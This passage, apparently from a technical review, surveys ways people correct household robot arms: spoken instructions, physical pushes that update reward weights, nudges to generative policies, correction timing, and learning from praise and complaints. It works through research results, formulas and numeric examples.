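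A new plan reaches the arm late if the policy is still carrying out an action chunk, a sequence of actions it predicted earlier. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) adds a small module that adjusts each action in a chunk using the latest camera image, while the large network plans at a slower rate. That should help the arm follow a bowl that somebody slides along the counter, but a spoken change of goal still has to pass through the large network.

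### Two earlier designs

Cui and colleagues' system is easy to mistake for one in which a robot works alone and takes spoken nudges. In fact, the person drives the arm throughout with a two-axis joystick, and the words change what the joystick does. An arm's hand can move in six ways, three of position and three of rotation, so the system needs a rule that turns two joystick values into six movements:

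movement = B × joystick position

B is a six-by-two table that a neural network computes from the person's words and, where relevant, the positions of objects. After the person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the hand towards the book. If the book reaches the shelf crooked, the person says "tilt down a little bit", and the same stick now tilts the hand. Pressing a button restores the earlier setting.

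Twelve students used the system on desk tasks such as opening a drawer by a small knob. They completed significantly more tasks with it than with a joystick rule that stayed fixed or a policy that worked alone after one instruction. The system needed only 50 full demonstrations and under two hours of recorded corrections. Some participants gave so many corrections that they were moving the hand one axis at a time. Words such as "tilt" and "rotate" were also ambiguous, because some people spoke from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's. The design suits a person with limited mobility who wants to operate an arm, but it does little for a resident who bought the robot to avoid doing the job.

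Shi and colleagues let the robot work alone until someone speaks. A high-level policy picks a short instruction about every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy turns it into movements of the robot's two arms. When a person says "move a bit to the left", those words temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction. The system stores them as training data for the high-level policy.

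The robot had to pack three objects into a small bag, make trail mix and clean a plate, with 20 trials per condition. Spoken corrections raised success by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the stage. Without them, the robot never got all three objects into the bag. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics, which makes the result more relevant to homes than most.

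The approach depends on the low-level policy having been trained on the words people use. Its training data for the bag task alone contained 1,200 different instructions, and whenever the researchers found themselves wanting to ask for a small adjustment, they recorded demonstrations of it. Even with a person correcting it, the robot was still far from perfect, because it could interpret an instruction correctly and carry it out badly.

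Later work has changed both halves of this design. In 2024 Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4V, then a leading model, worked poorly as the high-level policy, sometimes outputting a command to lower a gripper that was already touching the table. By 2026 general-purpose models were doing this job in *ExpressMM* and *HomeBody*. The low-level policy is often a VLA that its maker trained on many tasks, but its vocabulary is much narrower than a resident's. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) addresses this by extracting sentence patterns from a policy's training data, with slots for the action, the object and the destination. Software can then rephrase a person's request in a form that appeared in that data, so "No, the other bowl" might become "put the tomato in the white bowl". *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) instead searches for better wording, scoring each candidate by how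 much it improves the robot's performance over the original instruction, and leaves the policy unchanged.

### What one sentence can fix

Rewording an instruction helps only if the robot's mistake was about what to do. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which mistakes a person watching a VLA could correct. They ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on the 90 simulated tasks of LIBERO-90, whose instructions neither policy had trained on. One researcher then looked at every instruction that had failed at least once and sorted the failures into four types.

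| Type of failure | Share of failing instructions, OpenVLA-OFT | Share, π0.5 | Example | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Told to take "the middle bowl", the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image, not the middle of the row on the table | The right target |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Told to take the milk, it takes a can | The right target |
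| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | It reaches the right drawer but misjudges how far to move, and gets stuck | The size of a movement |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | It finishes the first half of the job and abandons the second | A plan |

The two policies differ in design but fail in nearly the same proportions, so the shares are less likely to be a quirk of one model. However, one person labelled the failures, which occurred on unfamiliar instructions in simulation. The shares also leave out a kind of mistake that matters a lot in homes. If someone asks a robot to put a wet mug on a flat surface and it sets the mug down neatly on a laptop, it has not failed at any of the four.

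Kwon and colleagues built a correction method only for execution misalignment. A person watches one failed attempt and writes one sentence. GPT-5 mini turns each clause into a direction of movement, a sign, a size and a time window, and software adds the resulting push to whatever the policy outputs:

corrected movement(t) = policy's movement(t) + w × φ(t)

Here w is the size of the push as a fraction of the largest step the controller allows. The word "slightly" sets w between 0.3 and 0.5, "more" between 0.5 and 0.8, and "much" between 0.8 and 1. φ(t) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within the time window, so the push fades in and out.

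In one task, the policy π0.5 had to put a black bowl in the top drawer, but it got stuck at the drawer until time ran out after 13.3 seconds. The correction was "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s", which adds a downward push with a strength, w, between 0.5 and 0.8 during the first half second. If w is 0.65 and the push peaks midway, the correction adds only as much downward travel as about 0.16 seconds of movement at full speed. This is enough because the policy keeps observing the scene, and from the hand's slightly different position it can finish the task by itself. The same correction turned 9 of 10 failed attempts at this task into successes.

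The example also shows that this method improves the robot's later attempts, not the current one, because nobody can notice a mistake and say "down" within the first half second of a movement. The correction keeps helping for as long as the robot makes the same error at the same point in the movement. The method worked worst on closing the top drawer, where the robot failed differently each time.

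Across the simulated tasks that resembled the policy's training, the method recovered 65 of 139 failures and raised overall success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On LIBERO-90 it recovered 33 of 328 failures and raised success from 27.1% to 34.4%. The recovery rate on LIBERO-90 was low mainly because the researchers wrote corrections for only four of the tasks, and most of the other failures were of types the method cannot fix. Some of the recoveries may be luck, since the study did not measure how often the robot would have succeeded on a second try without a correction.

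The results on a real arm are stronger. After the researchers moved the robot's base, π0.5 picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials. With one corrective sentence for each group of ten trials that was going wrong, it succeeded in all 30. A second set of trials with familiar objects gave the same result, and with a new object success rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes was 0 of 30 with or without a correction, as expected from the four types, because the robot never got past the first step.

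A correction that the robot applies every time can do harm. The researchers replayed one on all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. It rescued 5 of the 9 attempts that had failed and ruined 8 of the 41 that had succeeded, a net loss of three. Their formula for the gain shows when this happens:

gain = p × (share of failures rescued) − (1 − p) × (share of successes ruined)

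where p is how often the robot fails without help. For the microwave this is 0.18 × 5/9 − 0.82 × 8/41 = −0.06. With the same two shares, the correction would pay off only if the robot failed in more than about 26% of attempts. It worked on the moved arm because the robot was failing at nearly everything there and had few successes to ruin. The simulated totals hide this cost, since they count only second tries after a failure. In a home, the robot should apply such a correction only when it is failing often, or hold it back for a retry.

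The researchers wrote every correction themselves. They knew what the time windows were for and could revise a sentence that did not work, though most worked the first time. A resident is more likely to say "you keep missing the drawer", which gives no direction, size or time. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the corrections are valuable because a person judges these amounts. GPT-5 mini, given the same videos and up to ten tries, rescued nothing, but this was only one small model with a simple prompt. They argue that a stronger model is unlikely to be enough by itself, and point out that GPT-6 Astra still misjudges lift heights and timing when it controls a robot directly.

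Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot express "no, the other bowl". A push might move the hand to the other bowl once, but the policy would still aim for the wrong one. Over 70% of the failing instructions needed a new target or plan, so most corrections have to go to a planner above the policy that can change the goal. The planner also has to describe the bowl in a way the policy will interpret correctly. If a policy confuses the middle of the table with the middle of the image, "the white bowl" or a marked position is a safer instruction than "the other bowl".

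### Corrections that carry a reason or a rule

Unlike a push to the left, a sentence can also tell the robot what matters to the person. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method that uses this information. In its main example, which is similar to the wet mug, a robot is carrying coffee and the person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

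The robot in this method chooses its path with a reward function, which scores how good a behaviour is. The score is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as the distance between the cup and some object. If the laptop is not among the features, no choice of weights will keep the cup away from it. FLEX has a language model edit the list of features in three steps, based on what the person says. It adds the laptop, widens "laptop" to "electronic devices" so that a phone also counts, and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

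In seven simulated navigation tests, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is the best possible path. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm, and rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for its performance and for understanding what they meant. Their task was easier than a resident's, because the screen showed the robot's path next to the one it should have taken, and they only had to describe the difference.

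FLEX ignores amounts, so if someone says, "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", and the laptop is already on the list, the request has no effect. It also relies on the language model's common sense for the widening step, which suits preferences that most people share. If a resident wants nothing wet on one table because it belonged to a grandmother, the robot may avoid all wooden furniture.

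In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) present ARCHITECT, which uses a language model instead of a VLA. The language model writes a program that calls ready-made tools for finding, gripping and moving objects. When an attempt fails, the person gives a correction, and the model rewrites the program using a record of which step went wrong. One participant told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". This instruction is better than a distance because the person did not need to estimate one and it works for a shelf at any height. Kwon and colleagues' method cannot express this kind of stopping condition.

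After up to five corrections from an expert on each task, the robot completed 65 of 80 trials across eight real tasks, including folding a cloth and closing a drawer. It completed 30 when a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, and π0.5 on its own completed 29. The system stores each correction as a reusable skill. In a small study with six people, these stored skills cut the robot's average requests for help on a related task from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. The robot can still do only what its tools allow, and it acts on a correction after a failed attempt, so the correction cannot prevent that failure.

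### Vague words and a robot that answers

Residents will mostly say things like "a bit higher" and "not so hard", and a designer has to decide in advance how large a change each phrase should produce. The two systems with published values measure different things, but in both cases the designers had to choose the numbers by trial.

| What the person says | Kwon and colleagues: push, as a share of the largest step | Wang and colleagues: change in speed, force or closeness |
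|---|---|---|
| "slightly", "a bit" | 0.3 to 0.5 | about 1.5 times |
| "more", "faster" | 0.5 to 0.8 | 2 times |
| "much", "a lot" | 0.8 to 1 | up to 3 times |

A wrong guess matters less if the robot answers, because the person can correct it again. Wang and colleagues' robot responds to every request with a sentence such as "I'm moving twice as fast". If it cannot tell what the person wants, as with "This doesn't feel good" or a badly transcribed sentence, it changes nothing and asks an open question. It did this for 17% of remarks. All 18 participants preferred this version to one that made the same changes silently, and rated it as more responsive and easier to follow. But they were no more successful with it, and one thought the confirmations could become annoying over time. Confirming only large or uncertain changes would probably keep most of the benefit.

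The researchers also tested a version of the robot that listened, paused and then carried on as before. When people asked it to scratch higher up the arm, they noticed no change and gave it low ratings. But when they asked it to press harder or more gently while washing the arm, they rated it about as successful as the version that obeyed, and some said they had felt the force change.

An assessor therefore cannot treat users' satisfaction as evidence that a spoken correction works, at least for changes that are hard to see or feel. The robot's confirmation is not sufficient evidence either, because the language model generates "I'm reducing the pressure" before the arm has moved. A household robot should measure the force, speed or position after a correction and tell the person if it did not change.

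## Redirecting the robot by touch

A resident standing next to the robot can correct it without words by moving its forearm by hand. The push shows which way to move and by how much, which people often describe badly. The robot's software has to infer the reason for the correction, because a push doesn't include one.

### How an arm gives way

Robots that work near people often follow their planned path as though a spring joined the hand to it. Engineers call this impedance control. When something moves the hand off the path, the motors pull it back with

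force = stiffness × distance from the path + damping × difference in speed

In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons set a seven-jointed arm to a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre. A steady push of 15 newtons, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag of flour, would hold the arm's hand 5 centimetres off its path. In a second experiment they used 1,500 newtons per metre in one direction and 100 in the other two. The same push would move the hand 1 centimetre in the stiff direction and 15 centimetres in either of the others.

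An arm that yields to a light push suits a resident with weak hands, but a swinging cupboard door can also knock it off course. The robot also has to detect the push, which it can do by measuring the forces at its joints and subtracting those that its movement and load should cause. Pang and colleagues' software ignored forces below 4.5 newtons. A full mug weighs more than that, so a robot that misjudged its load might mistake the mug's weight for somebody pressing down.

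### Three ways to treat a push

Suppose the robot is carrying a cup over a laptop and a resident pushes its hand aside. The designer has to decide what the robot does when the resident lets go.

Robots usually treat a push as a disturbance and return to the old path, so a resident who wants the arm to avoid a laptop has to hold it away until it has passed. A robot can also treat the push as a one-off correction, bending its path near the point where the person pushed and keeping the rest of its plan. Or it can treat the push as evidence that its plan had the wrong priorities, change them and plan again.

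Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, used a simulation of a cup and a laptop to compare a robot that learned from pushes with one that only took detours. The learning robot avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. The other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person, because each push changed only the stretch of path around it.

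A detour is still better when the reason for the push is temporary. If a resident pushes the arm away from a child who has wandered into the kitchen, the robot should not avoid that part of the counter for the rest of the job.

### Turning a push into new priorities

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked out how a robot can learn from a push while it is still doing the task. Their robot plans with a reward function, a weighted sum of features like the one that FLEX edits:

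score of a path = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Here each feature measures a property of the whole path, such as its length or the cup's average height above the table. The robot follows the path with the highest score. It has the features but must learn their weights, which represent how much the person cares about each one.

The software begins by turning the push into a complete path that the person would presumably have preferred:

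preferred path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here μ sets how far a given push bends the path. A is a table of numbers that links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly while its two ends stay fixed.

The researchers then make two assumptions. The first is about people: they are more likely to make a push that leads to a higher-scoring path, and less likely to make one that costs a lot of effort. The other is that the true weights are probably close to the robot's current guess. With some approximations, the most probable weights after a push are

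new weight = old weight + α × (feature on preferred path − feature on planned path)

The constant α sets how far one push can move a weight. If the preferred path has less of a feature than the planned path, that feature's weight goes down.

Suppose the robot is carrying the cup about 40 centimetres above the table, and 40% of its path lies over the laptop. Height is on a scale where 0 is the table and 1 is half a metre above it. The robot starts with a weight of −1 for each metre of path and 0 for both height and the laptop, so it takes the straight line. The resident pushes the hand down and to the side. On the preferred path, the average height falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the share over the laptop from 0.4 to 0.1. With α = 1, the new weights are

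height: 0 + 1 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.2

laptop: 0 + 1 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.3

The table applies the old and new weights to three possible paths.

| Path | Length | Height | Share over laptop | Score before the push | Score after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and high | 1.00 m | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.00 | −1.28 |
| Preferred path, worked out from the push | 1.10 m | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.10 | −1.25 |
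| Low, right around the laptop | 1.15 m | 0.3 | 0 | −1.15 | −1.21 |

After one push, the low path around the laptop scores best of the three, and it goes further than the push did. The robot would also avoid a second laptop further along the table, which a detour would not achieve. With α = 0.5, the straight path would still score best, at −1.14 against −1.18 for the other two, and the resident would have to push again. A large α saves effort but lets one clumsy push change the robot's priorities. In practice, a push that lasts a second or two can produce several updates, because the software repeats the calculation for as long as it detects a force.

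Ten people tested a real robot arm that learned from their pushes as it carried a cup. The robot tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop, and the participants had to correct it by pushing. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing than with an arm that treated pushes as disturbances, and the learning arm came closer to the right path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other arm.

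Participants did not find the learning arm any more predictable. One told Bajcsy and colleagues that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode". A household robot could reduce this confusion by saying what it had changed, for example "I'll keep cups away from the laptop". The resident could then also object to the change.

The study was an easy test. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers showed them the robot's path and the correct one before each task. Only one weight could change in each task, so the robot could not learn about the wrong feature.

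### When one push changes several things

It is hard to move a seven-jointed arm sideways without also turning its hand. Suppose the resident pushes the arm to protect the laptop but also tips the cup, raising its tilt from 0 (upright) to 0.25. The update rule would then give tilt a weight of +0.25, and the robot would tend to carry the cup at an angle, which could make it spill.

*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018) changes the rule to prevent this. The software assumes the person meant to change only one thing at any moment, so it updates only the feature that changed most. In the example, the laptop feature changed most, by −0.3, so tilt keeps its old weight.

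The weight on height also stays the same, although the resident did want the cup lower. With only the laptop weight changed, the straight path still scores highest, at −1.12 against −1.13 and −1.15 for the others. The robot would need a second push of the same kind before it went around the laptop.

The experiments show the same trade-off. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident. This person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Twelve people then corrected a real arm. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the arm learned better weights by changing one at a time. When only the height was wrong, this method protected the angle, which was already right, but the arm learned the height less accurately.

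Across both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule produced fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. However, they did not push for less time or with less force. The rule is useful in a home, where most jobs involve several features, but it does not make people's pushes precise.

The designer also has to put all the features on comparable scales to identify which one changed most. If height is in centimetres and tilt in radians, height will almost always show the larger change.

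Another approach is to interpret several pushes together, as in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021). A resident might push the cup down and away from the laptop, find that it is now too low, and lift it a little. Considering only the lift, the robot could mistake it for a request to carry cups higher, when the resident only wanted to limit how low they go.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

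Both rules assume that the robot's list of features includes what the person cares about, but a maker cannot list everything that matters in every home. If a robot measures height but not tilt, and a resident turns the robot's wrist to keep a cup upright, the hand will also move up or down a little. The update rule will then attribute the whole correction to height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot check whether its features could explain the push at all. Their method relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. The software works out how the push changed the features it knows about, then finds the smallest push that would have made the same change:

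confidence = k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²))

Here k is the number of separate forces or torques in a push, and λ reflects how much people are assumed to dislike effort. If the actual push is close to the smallest one, the person probably meant to change those features. If it is much larger, most of the effort went into something the robot doesn't measure.

If a resident presses straight down with 10 newtons, and 9.5 newtons would have lowered the cup by as much, the squares of the two forces differ by 100 − 90.25 = 9.75. If the resident instead makes a 10-newton push that mainly turns the wrist, and 2 newtons straight down would have lowered the cup by as much, the difference is 100 − 4 = 96. The robot's confidence is then about a tenth of what it was for the downward push.

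To convert confidence into a probability, the researchers recorded pushes from twelve people whom they had told which feature to correct. They then calculated the confidence with and without that feature on the robot's list. The resulting probability, p, shrinks the update:

new weight = old weight + α × p × (feature on preferred path − feature on planned path)

If p is 1, this is the ordinary rule. If p is 0.1, a push that would have changed the height weight by 0.2 changes it by only 0.02. Bobu and colleagues write the rule with a minus sign because their robot minimises a cost rather than maximising a reward.

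In a study with twelve more people, the robot strayed significantly less from the right behaviour with this rule when participants corrected something that was not on its list. When they corrected something on the list, the rules did not differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they did not rate the robot as any better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because the new rule stops the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion but still leaves the cup tilted.

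The check can also fail when two features tend to change together. In a related test, people guided the arm by hand through a whole movement, keeping a coffee cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from people. Some participants also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the software inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. More examples helped because other participants had moved the cup close to the laptop. A robot that is pushed only once or twice in a kitchen may not get that evidence.

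A few words from the resident would solve much of this problem. FLEX can add a missing feature from a sentence but ignores amounts. Since a push has an amount but doesn't name a feature, a robot could take the feature from the sentence and the size of the change from the push. If a resident said "keep it upright" while turning the wrist, the software would apply the whole update to a tilt feature, adding one if necessary. When the resident pushes without speaking and the confidence is low, the robot could ask what they were trying to change.

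### Nudging a policy that has no weights

The update rules need a planner that scores paths. A VLA usually has no list of features with weights that a push could change, so touch has to work differently on a robot that runs one.

Researchers at MIT and NVIDIA developed a method that lets a person influence which movement a robot's policy picks, without changing the policy. They used a generative policy, which can produce many different movements for the same scene. MIT News' *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes a robot that reaches for a soapy bowl in a sink and slightly misses. The person can nudge the arm, point to the bowl in the robot's camera image, or trace a path to it on a screen. The software then looks for a movement that is valid under the policy and as close as possible to what the person indicated.

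The MIT and NVIDIA method steers the movement while the policy is still generating it. A diffusion policy, a common type of generative policy, starts with random numbers and refines them in steps until they form a movement. *RoboPrompt* (2026) describes the method as biasing this process towards the person's guidance. The policy's training keeps the result within movements it has learned are feasible. If a resident pushes the arm towards a box on a bookshelf, copying the push exactly might knock the books off, but the policy may have learned a way to reach the box without touching them.

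A nudge that selects among whole movements can select one that ends at the other bowl, which the corrections that Kwon and colleagues add to a policy's output cannot do.

MIT News reports that the method's success rate was "21 percent higher" than that of an alternative that did not use human input. It does not give the two rates, so the figure could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If the alternative succeeded half the time, the new method's rate would be 71% in the first case and 60.5% in the second. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real arm in a toy kitchen, and they want to make the sampling faster. A slow response matters more for touch than for speech, because the person has a hand on the arm while the software is working.

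*RoboPrompt* gives the designer more control over how closely the robot follows the person. A separate module turns a small amount of human guidance into a draft movement, which the policy then refines. The designer chooses the stage of refinement at which the draft enters. The earlier it enters, the more the policy can change it, and the further the movement may depart from what the person indicated. Late entry is probably better when a resident moves the arm away from a laptop, and early entry when the resident points vaguely at a sink full of dishes.

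Choosing among a policy's own movements works only if one of them is good. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the assumption behind these methods, that the policy can already produce a workable movement but often picks the wrong one. A nudge can therefore get the robot to the right bowl, but it cannot teach the robot to fold a shirt. It also doesn't change what the policy does the next day, although the robot could log the correction for later training, according to MIT News.

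### What the timing of a push adds

The timing of a push is also evidence of what the person wants. If the arm moves towards a red hole for two seconds and somebody grabs it just as it turns towards a blue one, they probably wanted the red hole, even if they have barely begun to push.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether software could use this information. They had recordings of 120 people supervising an arm that put blocks into matching coloured holes, with 3,585 corrections in all. Some of the arm's targets were deliberately wrong. The researchers trained one model to estimate how likely a person with a given goal would be to step in at each moment, and another to estimate the goal from where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it. They combined the two estimates as

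likelihood of a goal ∝ (likelihood of the timing)^0.8 × (likelihood of the place and direction)^0.2

If place and direction fit the red and blue holes equally well, but the timing is three times as likely for someone who wants red, the software would calculate the odds for red as 3^0.8, or about 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of 71%.

For pushes that began within the first 90% of the arm's movement, combining timing with place and direction gave a more accurate estimate than using either alone. When the researchers included pushes from the last 10%, place and direction alone did better. Many people waited that long, and by then the gripper was usually close to the right hole. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because most people released the gripper very near the goal. Timing is therefore useful in the first moments of an early push, when a robot that guessed the goal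 correctly could help move the gripper there and spare the person most of the effort. The researchers have not yet tried this on a live robot.

Their results also raise a doubt about the weight update, which assumes that people push to get a higher-scoring path. A model that predicted interventions only from the efficiency of the arm's path did worse than one that used seven properties of the motion, including whether the arm moved in the expected direction. People may sometimes push because a movement looks odd, even though it would have succeeded, and a robot that changed its weights after such a push would be learning from an unnecessary correction.

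Pang and colleagues found that most pushes in their study of eight people came two to four seconds after an error began. They therefore treated the robot's path just before the push as an example of what to avoid, and the corrected path as an example of what to do. With four corrections, learning from both paths improved the angle of a carried cup by about 20% compared with learning from the corrected path alone.

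The delay also means that a push may come far from the mistake that prompted it, since a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels one to two metres in that time. Participants pushed the arm even on runs without errors, first doing so about three seconds after the start. Some of the measured delay may therefore reflect when people felt ready to push, rather than how quickly they noticed a mistake. A robot that penalises whatever it was doing before each push will sometimes unlearn a correct movement.

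## Learning from praise, complaints and unspoken reactions

Saying "good robot" or "bad robot", or just groaning, takes a resident almost no effort, and people do it whether or not the robot can use it. Unlike a push, though, these reactions don't show the robot which way to move. Researchers have worked since the 2000s on robots that learn from praise and complaints. More recently they have tried to use reactions that people never meant as feedback.

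### What "bad robot" leaves out

A robot might carry a wet mug across the kitchen, brush a chair, set the mug on the bare table and turn back to the sink before the resident says "bad robot". The complaint could be about the chair, the table or the drips on the floor. Even if the robot correctly linked it to the table, the complaint would not specify whether the resident wanted the mug on the rack, in the sink or on a coaster.

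Complaints also come late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot's hand has moved on by then, and spoken praise or scolding takes even longer.

Credit assignment means matching feedback to the earlier actions that prompted it. The common solution is to spread the credit over recent actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave each recent action a share equal to the probability that the person was reacting to it. For a simulated car that chose an action every 0.15 seconds, they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

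Spreading blame across a robot's recent actions is wrong in almost every individual case, since a person usually means only one of them. It works over many repetitions because that action accumulates more blame than the ones around it, provided the surrounding actions vary. If a robot brushes the chair every time it heads for the table, both actions will keep being assigned blame.

Slower reactions need a longer window. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), people taught a program to play a bowling video game, and the method spread credit for each reaction over what the program had done 0.28 to 4 seconds earlier. At the pace of Figure's dishwasher run, a window that long would usually include parts of two actions.

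Knox and Stone's program finds an alternative to a criticized action by trial and error. Complaints lower the action's expected score until another action scores higher, and the program tries that one. A bad move in a video game does no harm, but a robot that has just learned not to use the table might try the laptop next, so in a kitchen people need to follow "no" with an instruction.

### What the robot should conclude from "good"

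Knox and Stone's method is called TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise its total score and has to work out which of many earlier actions earned each point. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive person has already done that work. Somebody who dislikes the placement of a Tetris block is thinking of the trouble it will cause several blocks later. TAMER therefore treats feedback as a finished verdict on how well an action will turn out in the long run. The program only has to predict the verdict and choose the action with the highest prediction:

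new prediction = old prediction + step size × (feedback − old prediction)

If the person gives no feedback, nothing changes, because they may have stopped watching.

Nine people used TAMER to train Tetris programs. By the third game the programs cleared an average of 66 lines, while the other learning methods cleared five or none. Some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so TAMER's advantage is fast early learning. Trainers also don't need to be good at the task. In *Deep TAMER*, after 15 minutes of training, six of nine people had a bowling program that played better than they did.

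MacGlashan and colleagues doubted that people judge the same action consistently. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square by the shortest route without crossing green ones. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The dog's first two runs were bad, alright or good, depending on the group. On the third run, every dog took the alright route, which avoids the green squares but is too long. Participants gave the first step of that run an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad before, and −18.3 if it had been alright.

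Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets feedback as a comment on whether an action beats what the robot normally does. The technical name for this quantity is the advantage:

advantage = long-run value of this action − average long-run value of the robot's current behaviour

The program adjusts its policy directly rather than storing a prediction. It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback.

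The two methods can diverge widely in the wet mug example. Suppose the resident privately scores the rack 10, the bare table 6 and the laptop 0, and praises or scolds the robot according to how much it has improved. For simplicity, assume that the TAMER robot's prediction changes to match the latest feedback, and that the robot tries each new place by chance.

| The robot's habit | Today it uses | Feedback | What a TAMER robot learns | What a COACH robot learns |
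|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Table | 6 − 0 = +6 | The table is worth 6, so it keeps using the table | Use the table more |
| Table | Rack | 10 − 6 = +4 | The rack is worth 4, so it goes back to the table | Use the rack more |
| Rack | Table | 6 − 10 = −4 | (It never formed this habit) | Use the table less |

The TAMER robot keeps choosing the table because the step from laptop to table was a bigger improvement than the step from table to rack. It also ignores silence, so it doesn't respond when the praise for the table stops. The COACH robot learns to use the rack, and the table placement that earned "good robot" in the first week earns "bad robot" in the third. TAMER would do better with a resident who always gave 6 for the table and 10 for the rack. It would choose the rack as soon as it had tried both, while each +6 would strengthen a COACH robot's habit of using the table, so it would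 change more slowly.

The dog experiment is good evidence against a fixed scale, but it fits COACH's formula only partly. In that formula, an alright dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet the alright dogs got the harshest average feedback of the three groups. Participants seem to have judged the dog against the behaviour they wanted as well as its usual behaviour, and perhaps they lost patience. Knox and Stone had already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves.

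MacGlashan and colleagues also tried both methods on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, it learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the simpler ones but tended to forget them. In one demonstration, the trainer gave the TAMER robot many quick rewards for staying still whenever it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was much less than the robot had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for driving. A resident who responds to a correct action with a mild "fine" could have the same effect.

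The trainer in these robot tests was one of the researchers, who knew which teaching strategies would work well with COACH. COACH shifted all feedback back by 0.2 seconds and spread it over earlier actions, giving older ones less weight. The weight halved about every 0.45 seconds for ordinary rewards, but took nearly four minutes to halve for a special larger reward. The larger reward let the trainer praise a whole sequence at once, which most residents have no tool for doing. A household robot could similarly apply "good" to the latest action and "well done, the whole table looks great" to the whole task.

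Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on behaviour that is worse than necessary, even when the feedback equals the advantage. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for that kind of feedback and two others.

Designers can now have a robot interpret different remarks in different ways. A language model can tell that "better" compares what the robot did with its habits, while "perfect" judges the action itself. "Good robot" on its own is ambiguous, so the robot should probably let it change only choices that are easy to reverse.

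### Praise that encourages or points ahead

People also praise robots for reasons that have little to do with judging what the robot did. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated kitchen robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could not instruct her or act for her, only send positive or negative messages by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it.

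Thomaz and colleagues told participants that the messages were feedback, but 15 of the 18 sent positive messages about an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with it to deserve praise, so they must have meant "pick that up next". The learning software credited the praise to whatever she had just done. Any method that assigns feedback only to past actions will make this mistake.

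On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive, and most participants sent more positive than negative messages even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was mostly getting things wrong. Several believed that she would learn better from encouragement. Another possible reason, according to Thomaz and colleagues, is that people felt Sophie ignored negative messages, because she showed no immediate response to them.

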